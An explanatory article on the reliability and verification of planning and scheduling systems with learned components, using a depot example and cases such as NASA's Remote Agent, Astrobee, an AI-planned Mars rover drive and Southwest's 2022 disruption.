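# Reliability and verification of planning and scheduling systems with learned components

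## What do planning and scheduling systems do, and which parts can be learned?

Automated planning and scheduling is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with deciding what to do, in what order and with which resources. A *planner* is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A *scheduler* assigns times and resources to tasks that have already been chosen. Airlines use planners to choose flight paths, and robots use them to cross a room without hitting anything.

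Engineers used to write every part of these programs by hand: the description of the world, the estimates that steer the search, and the rule that picks the next action. Now one of those parts is often a *learned component*, which a machine-learning system fits to data or a language model writes. A learned component can save a great deal of expert labour and computing time, but it removes one of the usual reasons to trust the program, which is that an engineer chose the part's behaviour and could explain the choice.

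### A depot, a truck and four packages

Suppose a depot has four packages and one truck that can carry at most two, and a customer across town wants all four. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the truck and each package are and which of the truck's two slots are free. An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects* are the facts that it makes true or false. The *goal* is also a set of facts, in this case that all four packages are at the customer's. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that begins in the starting state, meets each action's preconditions when that action is taken, and ends in a state where the goal holds.

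Planners usually read all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from 1998. Loading a package looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?s - slot ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?l) (at ?p ?l) (free ?s))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?s)
               (not (at ?p ?l))
               (not (free ?s))))
```

The words with question marks are variables. To load package ?p into slot ?s at place ?l, the truck and the package must both be at ?l and the slot must be free. Afterwards, the package is in the slot and no longer at ?l, and the slot is no longer free. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same. The planner then fills in the variables with every combination of objects, which gives 16 concrete loading actions for four packages, two slots and two places. The limit of two packages is implicit, because when both slots are full,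 no loading action has all its preconditions true.

The *domain model* describes the states and actions that a planner searches, including what each action requires and changes. The same model can be used for any depot of this kind. A separate task file supplies the objects, the starting state and the goal.

The shortest plan here has 11 actions: load two packages, drive, unload them, drive back, load the other two, drive, unload them. Carrying the packages one at a time also works but takes 15 actions. A computer could find the shorter plan by trying everything, since the truck and packages have only 144 possible arrangements (ignoring which slot a package sits in). With forty packages, there are about 475 trillion arrangements, so planners need *search guidance*, an estimate of which options to explore first. When the estimate is a number, planning researchers call it a *heuristic*. A simple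 heuristic for the depot counts two actions for each package still waiting, one to load it and one to unload it, and one action for each package already in the truck. At the start, this gives an estimate of 8 actions, while the shortest plan has 11.

A *policy* is a rule that maps each state directly to an action, without search. One such rule is: at the depot, load a package if one is waiting and a slot is free, otherwise drive to the customer; at the customer's, unload if anything is aboard, otherwise drive back. Following this rule until every package has arrived results in the same 11 actions, but the policy never produces a list of them.

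A scheduler at the same depot is given the deliveries and decides when each one happens and on which run. Say the drive takes 30 minutes each way, the truck is free from 9:00, and two of the packages must arrive by 9:45. A *schedule* assigns those two to the 9:00 run and the rest to the 10:00 run. If the 30 minutes came from a learned traffic forecast and the drive actually takes 50, the two urgent packages will be late no matter how good the scheduler is.

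### Four places for a learned component

In June 2022, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS, 2022) held the first workshop on Reliable Data-Driven Planning and Scheduling, which was dedicated to the reliability of planning systems with learned parts. One of its examples was a weather forecast inside a model of flight actions. The series kept that name until 2024. Its successor, ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning* (2025), widened the scope, in particular to planning models generated by language models.

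A learned component can be the domain model (or a forecast inside it), the search guidance, the policy, or a language model that writes plans or models.

American Airlines has since tried something very similar to the workshop's flight example. Contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold and humid air, warm the climate, and small changes of route or altitude can avoid many of them. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a model trained on satellite images used weather data to predict the probability that a visible contrail would form. The airline's flight planner added the estimated warming to its costs, at $50 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, and then searched for a route with conventional algorithms. Over 17 weeks in 2025, the contrail rate was 11.6% lower for the 1,232 flights eligible for avoidance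 than for a randomised control group. It was 62% lower among the 112 flights that flew a contrail-avoiding plan, but dispatchers chose which flights got such a plan, so the randomisation supports only the 11.6% figure.

Learned guidance has been tested in flight on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that moves about inside the International Space Station. Its trajectory solver starts with a guess at the path, normally a straight line, and improves it until it meets every constraint on speed, thrust and clearance. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, trained a neural network on about 13,000 solved problems to supply a better guess. In flight tests in February 2025, the average number of solver iterations for manoeuvres with rotation fell from 634 to 254. A starting guess isn't strictly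 a heuristic, but it also directs the computation towards promising solutions. Segler and Preuss (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, provide an earlier and clearer example of a learned heuristic, a network that guides a tree search for ways of making a target molecule.

Astrobee has also run a learned policy, a network that replaced its standard control of position and orientation. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained this network entirely in a simulator on the ground, using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The network controlled the robot directly, whereas the one in the other Astrobee experiment guided a solver.

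Language models have also planned routes for a Mars rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models chose from orbital images and slope data. Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, tested the commands on a virtual replica of it before sending them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers made minor changes, for example at a narrow corridor where ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. This is slightly at odds with JPL's statement that the AI worked from the same imagery as human planners. The two drives show that this arrangement can work when engineers review the route first, but they provide very little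 evidence of how often the waypoints would be bad.

### Why the place matters

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid in its model. Learned guidance does not affect soundness, because the search still applies only actions whose preconditions hold and stops only when its own test finds the goal satisfied. The heuristic affects only which state the search explores next. In the depot example, a very poor heuristic might make the search consider thousands of unnecessary trips before it reached the goal, but it could not make the planner return a plan that puts a third package on the truck.

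In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write heuristics as Python code, kept the best of 25 for each domain (a family of tasks with the same kinds of actions) and plugged it into an ordinary planner. Every plan was valid by construction, even on tasks far larger than those used to select the heuristics (up to 488 blocks to stack, compared with 29 in training). With heuristics from DeepSeek R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for a standard hand-designed heuristic. In one domain, Floortile, it did worse than the standard heuristic, solving 4 tasks instead of 10. Poor heuristics typically cause the planner to run out of time without returning a plan.

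A learned heuristic can cause two other problems, neither of which makes the plan invalid. The first is that the plan may cost more than necessary. A\*, the standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost plans, always explores the state with the smallest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to go. It guarantees a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates. Formally, h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s, where h\*(s) is the true cost of the lowest-cost plan from s. A learned heuristic that overestimates can lead A\* to the 15-action plan for the depot, which delivers the packages but uses four more drives than necessary.

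Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, found a way to get the guarantee back. Their language model writes a heuristic together with a proof of admissibility, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the proof. The proof needs only two facts about the heuristic:

- h(s) = 0 in every goal state;
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever an action a, with cost c(a), leads from s to s′.

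Each action in a plan can then lower the value by at most that action's cost, and the value must end at zero, so the starting value cannot exceed the cost of the plan. The depot heuristic meets these conditions. Loading a waiting package turns a two into a one, unloading it at the customer's turns a one into a zero, driving changes nothing, and no action lowers the total by more than one. In the experiments, the model produced accepted proofs for all 13 domains, and the planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for finding lowest-cost plans.

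A learned heuristic can also make the planner miss a plan. Many heuristics return infinity for states that seem to have no path to the goal, and the search permanently discards those states. If a learned heuristic wrongly returns infinity for at least one state on every path to the goal, the planner reports that no plan exists when one does. The proofs in *LeanPlan* certify that a returned plan is optimal, but not that a task is unsolvable.

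Astrobee's solver showed the same pattern with real hardware. When the obstacles differed from those in the training data, the network's guess often passed through them. The solver, not the network, was responsible for keeping the robot clear of obstacles, so it had to repair the path. This took slightly more iterations on average than starting from a straight line (3,065 against 2,855). Banerjee and colleagues write that both starting points led to the same final trajectory, but their average costs don't fit that claim well when there were obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the final cost was 0.65 from the learned guess and 0.58 from the straight line. With familiar ones, it was 0.39 from the learned guess and 0.57 from the straight line. This type of solver settles on a local optimum, so the starting point may have determined which one it reached.

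A learned domain model, by contrast, can lead a sound planner to produce plans that fail, because soundness only guarantees that a plan is valid in the model. If the last effect in the PDDL above, which marks a slot as occupied, were deleted, a sound planner would load all four packages into the same slot, drive once and unload, for a plan of nine actions. The plan would be valid in the model and shorter than the correct one, but impossible to carry out. Such errors also occur without machine learning. Pereira and colleagues found one in the training set of the 2023 planning competition, in a task whose starting state listed the same tile as both occupied by a robot and clear, so that a second robot could move onto it. An engineer can find that contradiction by reading the PDDL file. But no line in a contrail forecast would reveal that it is wrong over one stretch of the Atlantic, and the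 planner would still use it to route flights.

A policy does not produce a plan that engineers can inspect in advance. They can record what it does in a simulator, but each recording covers one run from one starting state, and the simulator only approximates the real system. The evidence for a policy therefore tends to be a record of its behaviour. For example, *LeLaR* (2025) studies a learned controller that points the small satellite InnoCube. It compares the controller's manoeuvres in orbit with simulated ones and with those of the satellite's default controller. This is useful evidence about those manoeuvres, but extending it to all others requires a separate argument.

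A reviewer can inspect a language model's plan before it is executed, but the plan doesn't come from a sound search. Corrêa and colleagues note that invalid plans are a common problem when language models plan directly. A *plan validator*, a program that steps through a finished plan and checks it against a domain model, can catch these plans if the domain model is trustworthy. If the language model also wrote the domain model, that model may contain errors that lead the validator to accept a plan that won't work.

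### The vocabulary of checking

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification and the model fit the real task. A proof that the depot's planner never puts more than two packages on the truck is verification. If the truck's real limit is 500 kilograms and two of the packages weigh 600 kilograms together, the proof is still correct, but a plan that loads both will overload the truck. Similarly, the rover's virtual replica can only flag a sand ripple that is in its terrain data.

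"Never more than two packages on the truck" is a *safety property*, a statement that the system never reaches certain bad states, or reaches them with at most a stated probability. Testing it requires a *test oracle*, a procedure that decides whether the behaviour seen in a test is right or wrong. The oracle for this property is simple to write because it only has to count packages. It is much harder to judge whether the truck should have left at 9:00 with one slot empty, because the answer depends on everything that could have happened afterwards.

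*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use, such as the unfamiliar obstacles on the Space Station, or forty packages in December at a depot whose training data come from quiet weeks in spring. It is worse in a *closed loop*, which is the system and its environment taken together, where each action changes the next state the system observes. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph an image classifier receives next, but a truck that leaves half empty returns to a fuller depot than it otherwise would have, so a single poor decision can lead to states that the policy's training data never contained.

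## How do hand-engineered planners fail, and how have they been checked?

Planners failed long before they had learned components. Suppose engineers wrote every part of the depot's planner by hand. The program may contain a bug that makes it hang, even though its domain model is correct. The domain model may be wrong, perhaps because an engineer forgot that unloading a package frees a slot. Or both may work as the designers intended until a flood closes the main road and every truck in the city needs a new route at once, which nobody designed the planner to handle.

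Each failure needs a different kind of check. A programmer can look for the bug without knowing anything about depots, but only someone who knows how the truck works will notice the missing effect. Checking the planner against its specification won't reveal the flood problem, because floods aren't in the specification.

NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled a spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999, had all these kinds of problems, and its developers documented them in detail.

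### The Remote Agent

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to try out new technology, including an ion engine. Operators normally control a spacecraft by sending it a fixed list of timed commands. The Remote Agent accepted goals instead. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, give the two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The software had three main parts:

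- The planner-scheduler turned goals into a timed plan, using a hand-written model of the spacecraft. In that model, working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, and taking a picture required the camera to point at the asteroid. The planner therefore added any turns that the spacecraft needed to make.
- The executive broke each task in the plan into commands, ran several tasks at the same time and checked that the commands took effect.
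- Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to infer what had failed, and suggested a repair. If the repair didn't work, the executive asked the planner for a new plan.

The search and reasoning programs, which the developers called engines, were general-purpose. For another mission, engineers would keep the engines and write new models.

### Checks before the flight

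In 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of the executive with a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a finite system can reach. This suits software that runs several tasks at once, because the programmer doesn't control when the processor switches between tasks, and a model checker tries every possible order.

The group studied how tasks avoid interfering with each other. One task may need the camera on while another wants it off, so each task first locks the property it needs in a shared table. A monitoring process sleeps until something changes, then compares the table with the actual state of the spacecraft. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe two requirements for this code. The first is that a task releases all its locks before it ends. They wrote the other in temporal logic, a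 notation for statements about time:

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". In other words, whenever a locked property stops holding, every task that depends on it eventually detects this and stops.

The model checker, SPIN, could not read the executive's code, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines of LISP as a simplified 500-line model. This took 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one more week. Each run explored up to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. The group found five errors, all of which were also in the real code. Four violated the requirements, and the fifth only wasted time. The group had not proved that the simplified model preserved every bug, so the analysis could not rule out further errors.

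The team did the rest of the checking more conventionally, starting with the scenario it expected to fly and varying the goals, the timing of faults and the spacecraft's responses. A six-day scenario took less than an hour on simple simulators. The testbeds with real flight hardware could not run faster than real time, and the team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore ran 269 planner tests on ordinary workstations, repeating them for six releases of the software, but only two tests on the testbed most like the spacecraft.

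Engineers responsible for the spacecraft's subsystems reviewed records of what the Remote Agent did in normal scenarios. A program also checked the Remote Agent's commands against the flight rules, which are written restrictions on how to operate the spacecraft. As a last resort, operators or the spacecraft's fault protection could switch off the Remote Agent with a single command.

### The deadlock in flight

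The experiment began on 17 May 1999. The planner produced a correct first plan, but it had to undo and retry far more choices than in a ground test the day before. The team later found that the spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground. Bernard and colleagues reasonably count this as evidence that the planner was robust to late changes, but it also means that the final ground test checked a different task from the one the planner was given in flight.

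The Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. Around 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and the software was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team collected more information, ended the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon.

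Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for the other, which is called a *deadlock*. One of them repeated these steps:

1. Compare a counter of incoming events with its value last time.
2. If the two numbers are equal, sleep until the next event.
3. Record the new value and send a signal to the other task.

The counter was meant to stop the task from going to sleep if an event had already arrived. If an event arrived before step 1, the numbers differed and the task stayed awake. If an event arrived while the task was asleep, it woke the task. But if the processor switched to the other task between steps 1 and 2, and that task sent its event, the first task had already found the numbers equal, so it went to sleep and missed the event. The other task would send nothing more until it received the signal in step 3, so neither task could continue.

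The standard fix is to make steps 1 and 2 a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. The team wrote a patch, but mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario in about ten hours overnight. It ran on Friday and completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. According to JPL, the Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults in the experiment.

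Friday's run also had an unplanned fault. A message about the ion engine was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, which from then on had a wrong estimate of the engine's state, though this turned out to be harmless.

### Why the earlier checks missed the deadlock

One of the five errors from 1997 had exactly the same pattern. The process that monitored the locks also checked a counter and then went to sleep, with a gap in between. But the 1997 analysis did not cover the code that failed in flight, because programmers wrote that code later and nobody extended the analysis to it. Havelund and colleagues explain that they aimed to evaluate the method, and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

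The error depended on timing, so testing missed it. It did not appear in over 300 hours of system-level tests, although the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground. Repeating a test may not produce a new order of events, and an order that is rare on a testbed may be more common on the spacecraft.

The team had also focused its formal tests on the models, expecting those tests to exercise the engines too. Bernard and colleagues defend this choice for code that has been stable for years, but concede that newer code needed more direct checks. They recommend formally verifying the engines, a cost that several missions could share. Because the Remote Agent was an experiment, NASA did not hold it to the testing standards for ordinary flight software, so its record may make conventional practice look somewhat worse than it was.

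After the failure, the Ames group tested whether model checking could have found the bug. On Friday morning it received the executive's source code without being told where the fault was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others wrote a simplified version in Java, translated it automatically for SPIN, and had found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The test was not quite blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The result is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the bug with no idea where to look.

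### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A program can also keep running but be of little use. After a severe winter storm in December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Press reports at the time blamed much of the disruption on the airline's crew-scheduling software.

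The official findings don't settle whether that was right, because they cover how Southwest treated passengers and don't identify a cause of the cancellations. The US Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) restates the findings that the airline failed to provide prompt or proper refunds, prompt flight notifications and adequate customer service. Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* reports that the Department closed a separate investigation into the airline's holiday schedule as part of the settlement.

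Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, told the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the weather was worse than forecast and that the airline was not resilient enough to winter conditions. Problems with de-icing and frozen ground equipment forced the airline to cancel almost all flights for about a day and a half at both Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest stations. A quarter of its flight crews were based at these two airports.

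Southwest's crews usually worked three-day sequences of flights. When a crew could not start its sequence, its later flights had no crew either. Communication between the operations centre, the airports and the crew schedulers also deteriorated, so Southwest cancelled flights one after another, close to departure, rather than in planned batches. The schedulers could not update crew assignments fast enough.

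The software could suggest new crews for uncovered flights only if it had up-to-date schedules. In the depot example, this would be like asking for a plan when the starting state lists the truck at the depot but it is actually stuck across town. The planner might work perfectly and still produce a useless plan. Watterson also acknowledged that the software itself needed a new function for handling a large backlog of disrupted crew sequences. His testimony does not establish whether that function alone would have prevented the breakdown.

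The weather cannot be the whole explanation, because many other airlines recovered quickly, as committee chair Maria Cantwell noted in the US Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). Southwest also had some warning. Airline Weekly reports that Watterson confirmed the company knew of concerns its pilots' union had raised before the breakdown. This evidence doesn't show how much of the damage came from the software rather than from equipment, communication or management.

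To recover, Southwest made the problem smaller by cancelling two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December. It moved crews and aircraft to where it needed them and returned to a full schedule on 30 December. It later spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruptions. In the first nine months of 2025, it ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The US Department of Transportation credits these investments for the improvement, but Southwest had invested over $1 billion across its operations since the breakdown, so the rankings are weak evidence of the effect of the crew software alone.

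### Repairing a faulty domain model

Bercher et al. observe in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that even planning experts are prone to errors when writing a domain model. The spacecraft team also had trouble with modeling. Specialists in each reasoning engine wrote the models for their own engine, so knowledge of a single device, such as the camera, was spread across three groups. Bernard and colleagues recommend that spacecraft experts write the models themselves, using simpler languages and tools.

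Engineers can also use failed test cases to find and correct errors. Suppose the depot's engineer forgot to specify in the model that unloading a package frees its slot. In the model, the truck can carry two packages to the customer but can never load another, so the planner reports that delivering four packages is impossible. The engineer knows that the 11-action plan works, so the model must be wrong.

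Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023) automated this kind of correction in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*. Their program takes a flawed model and a plan known to work, and searches for the best set of changes that makes the plan valid. It found an optimal repair within one second for all but one of the flawed models in their benchmark.

A repair that makes the fewest possible changes to a planning domain can still be wrong. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, by Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, seeks such repairs, where a change removes a condition, removes an effect or adds an effect. In the depot, adding the missing effect to the unloading action is enough. Deleting the condition that a package needs a free slot is also a single change that makes the 11-action plan valid, but it allows the truck to carry forty packages at once.

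Example plans are not always available. *One Repair to Rule Them All* (Gragera and Muise, 2024) uses only a set of planning tasks. It finds a repair for each task, then searches for one repaired model that covers the whole set, which helps to avoid a correction that fits one task but fails on others. In the depot, however, more tasks would not settle which repair is right, because removing the free-slot condition makes all the delivery tasks solvable. The engineer would need a test that should fail, such as loading a third package onto a full truck.

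Some errors pass all of these tests. The missing effect that led to the impossible nine-action plan leaves every delivery task solvable and the correct 11-action plan valid, so a person would have to spot the problem in the planner's own plan.

### Can engineers trace every fault?

Conventional checking works largely because engineers can read each rule, trace a failure to a line of code or a constraint, and analyse what a correction will affect. When the Remote Agent deadlocked, for example, the team traced the failure to a missing critical section and could then explain exactly how the deadlock happened and how to prevent it.

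Of the 580 problem reports the project collected, 233 concerned the planner. About 45% of those related to its model, and fewer than 10% to its search engine. Many of the planner's problems were found in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. In most of these cases, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. When its search reached a dead end, the planner undid its most recent choice and tried another. If an earlier choice had caused the dead end, the planner could spend all its time revising later ones.

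There were several reasons for this. The testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but some turns took over an hour. Mission managers had also asked for changes that led the team to compress the six-day scenario into two days, which removed the spare time between activities. One failure depended on a combination of three durations: starting the engine, turning from the thrusting position to the first asteroid, and waiting for the next chance to take pictures. The automatically generated tests covered only interactions between pairs of values, so they could not reliably find it.

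In that case the failure came from a combination of rules, none of which had to be wrong, so an engineer could have checked each one and still missed it. Bernard and colleagues similarly attribute their wider trouble with models to parts that could rest on conflicting, unwritten assumptions. Because the model was readable, they were able to explain the three-way interaction afterwards, and they note that an equation could describe the dangerous combinations. They never found the cause of the lost engine message, even though the system was hand-written.

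It is also easier to analyse how a correction affects the validity of existing plans than how it affects the planner's behaviour. If an engineer changes the conditions for loading a package, the definition of a valid plan implies that the change does not affect the validity of any plan without a loading action. But the same change may lead the planner to choose a different plan, or to search for much longer, even when its old plan is still valid.

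The Remote Agent team therefore had to analyse and retest even small model changes. From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed software change. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because less and less time remained to test changes. Often it was safer to leave a known bug in place and restrict the scenario so that it would not matter.

The team also used its understanding of the model to choose better tests. The planner might have to produce a new plan at any second of the two-day scenario, which gave 172,800 possible start times. The engineers worked out 25 boundaries, times at which the structure of the plan would change, and found two more bugs by running 88 tests at, near or between them. They also concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times (roughly 14 minutes in two days), and prepared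 procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened. The estimate relied on the engineers having found all the important boundaries by hand.

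## What goes wrong when the planner's model is learned?

Engineers usually test a learned model by averaging its prediction errors on recorded data that it was not trained on. A low average error is good evidence that the model will be accurate in situations like the recorded ones. But a planner compares many possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, so it is more likely to pick a plan if the model overestimates how well that plan will turn out.

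### The cheapest-looking plan

Suppose ten plans each have a true cost of 100, and a learned model estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is about 84.6 on average. With 1,000 plans, the lowest estimate is about 67.6 on average, because the planner searches more plans with an equally accurate model.

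Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for three equally good options. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart, because the best option then nearly always has the best estimate.

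In the example of the ten plans, the wrong estimate does no harm because every plan costs the same. The choice becomes harmful when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose the depot has a familiar route that costs 95, which the model estimates exactly, and ten unfamiliar routes that cost 110, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 10. There is about a 50% chance that the model estimates the cost of at least one unfamiliar route at less than 95. With 1,000 unfamiliar routes this is practically certain, so the planner would send the truck on an unfamiliar route even though the familiar one costs less.

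A limit on predicted risk doesn't solve this. If the planner looks for the fastest route with a predicted accident risk below some threshold, it will tend to find fast routes whose risk the model underestimates. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that meeting a limit on a predicted quantity does not prove that the prediction is correct.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true costs of such plans vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's errors have the same standard deviation, the correction halves each estimate's distance from 100, so an estimate of 80 becomes 90. To apply the correction, engineers need to know how large the model's errors are, which they often don't for plans unlike anything in the training data.

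### Evidence from learned world models

In robotics, a learned domain model is often called a *world model*, and is typically a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a series of actions. Many planners use these models to search for a plan with the *cross-entropy method*. The planner samples a few hundred action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.

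Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran this search for 30 rounds and executed the current plan in a simulator after every round. The Wall task involves moving through a door between two rooms. Over 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the planner's current plans failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

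In tests of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven stopped solving between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six stopped solving at most 8%. Restricting the actions to the range seen in training reduced this loss from 52% to 37% on the Wall task. It made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted. The model's predictions were nearly useless for telling failing plans from successful ones, because the search had selected both kinds for their predicted success.

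Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small second network to infer which actions would produce the predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions didn't match. Success on Wall rose to 76%. Part of the original problem was in the training data, where some position labels disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies planners that rate outcomes with a score learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task. With a perfect score instead, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task, which suggests that the learned score caused most of the decline. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a world model exploited the model's false prediction that a cube would attach to the robot's arm even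 when the hand missed it. Retraining the models on the failures raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% for one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% for another.

But planners also fail by searching too little. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, checked how the model rated a known solution to each task. If the model rated it above everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault. This explained 29 of 34 failures with one model on PushT, a task in which a T-shaped block must be pushed into place. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model never rated the known solution above the planner's candidates. Averaging the actions from similar human or scripted demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When the model chose among the demonstrations, at most 87 were solved.

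Jia and colleagues also attribute 19 of 25 failures on Wall to search, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. Both could be right, because a planner may reject a working plan in favor of one that the model scores too highly, yet never try another working plan that the model would have scored even higher.

*IMWM* (2026) supports the view that search matters. Replacing the learned predictions with the true dynamics barely improved the planner, and made it worse on one task. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its returns by nearly the same amount, so the planner with the more sophisticated search showed no sign of exploiting the model more. The selection of errors is therefore common but not universal, and developers need to measure it for their own combination of model, planner and task.

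### Small errors over many steps

Even without selection, a model is more likely to make a wrong prediction somewhere in a longer plan. If it predicts each step correctly with an independent probability of 0.99, it gets all 50 steps of a plan right with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. The probability is 90% for the depot's 11-action plan and 13% for a 200-step plan. To get all 50 steps right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 99.9% accurate at each step.

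Real errors are rarely independent. If the model has the wrong rule for loading, it will make an error every time the truck loads a package, but none in plans without loading. The 1% error rate was also measured on the test data. If the planner favours plans that look better because of the model's errors, the error rate in its chosen plans will be higher.

When a model predicts quantities, the total error can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose a traffic forecast underestimates every drive by one minute. The truck is one minute late at its first stop, two at its second and ten at its tenth, for a total of 55 minutes over ten stops. Over 20 stops the total is 210 minutes, nearly four times as much. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a general bound under which the error in a plan's predicted return can grow with the square of the plan's length.

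Planners can limit the accumulation of errors by observing the real state every few steps and replanning. This helps less if an early step is irreversible or the model makes the same mistake each time. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, a planner that replanned succeeded on the cube task 70% of the time. Adding their check raised this to 81%, so replanning alone had not removed the problem.

### Learning an action from recorded runs

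Models like the depot's PDDL file can be learned from data in a way that rules out the most dangerous errors. The data are *trajectories*, recordings of successful runs that list the state before each action, the action, and the state afterwards. Many models may fit the same recordings. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) warns that a learned model may be too permissive, allowing plans that can't be carried out or that don't reach the goal.

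Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, asked what a planner can do if it must never fail. They call a learned model *safe* if, whenever it allows an action in some state, the action is really possible there and really has the predicted result. Any plan that is valid in a safe model therefore works in reality. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended the method to actions with variables, such as "load package ?p into slot ?s at place ?l". It works as follows:

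1. For each action, start by listing every possible fact about its variables, and the negation of every fact, as a precondition. List no effects.
2. For each recorded use of the action, delete every precondition that did not hold beforehand. The action worked without it, so it can't be necessary.
3. Add as an effect everything that became true or false during the action.

Four facts can describe the variables of the depot's loading action: the truck is at the place, the package is at the place, the slot is free, and the package is in the slot. The initial model requires all four facts and their negations. These eight preconditions contradict each other, so the model never allows loading. The algorithm then reads one recording of a package being loaded and deletes the four preconditions that did not hold. The remaining four require that the truck and the package are at the place, the slot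 is free, and the package isn't already in the slot. The algorithm takes the effects from the recorded changes: the package is in the slot, it is no longer at the place, and the slot is no longer free.

This matches the hand-written action from the PDDL example except for one extra precondition, which makes no difference because a package at the depot is never already in the truck. One recording was enough to learn all 16 concrete loading actions. The 2017 version had no variables, so it would have needed an example of each.

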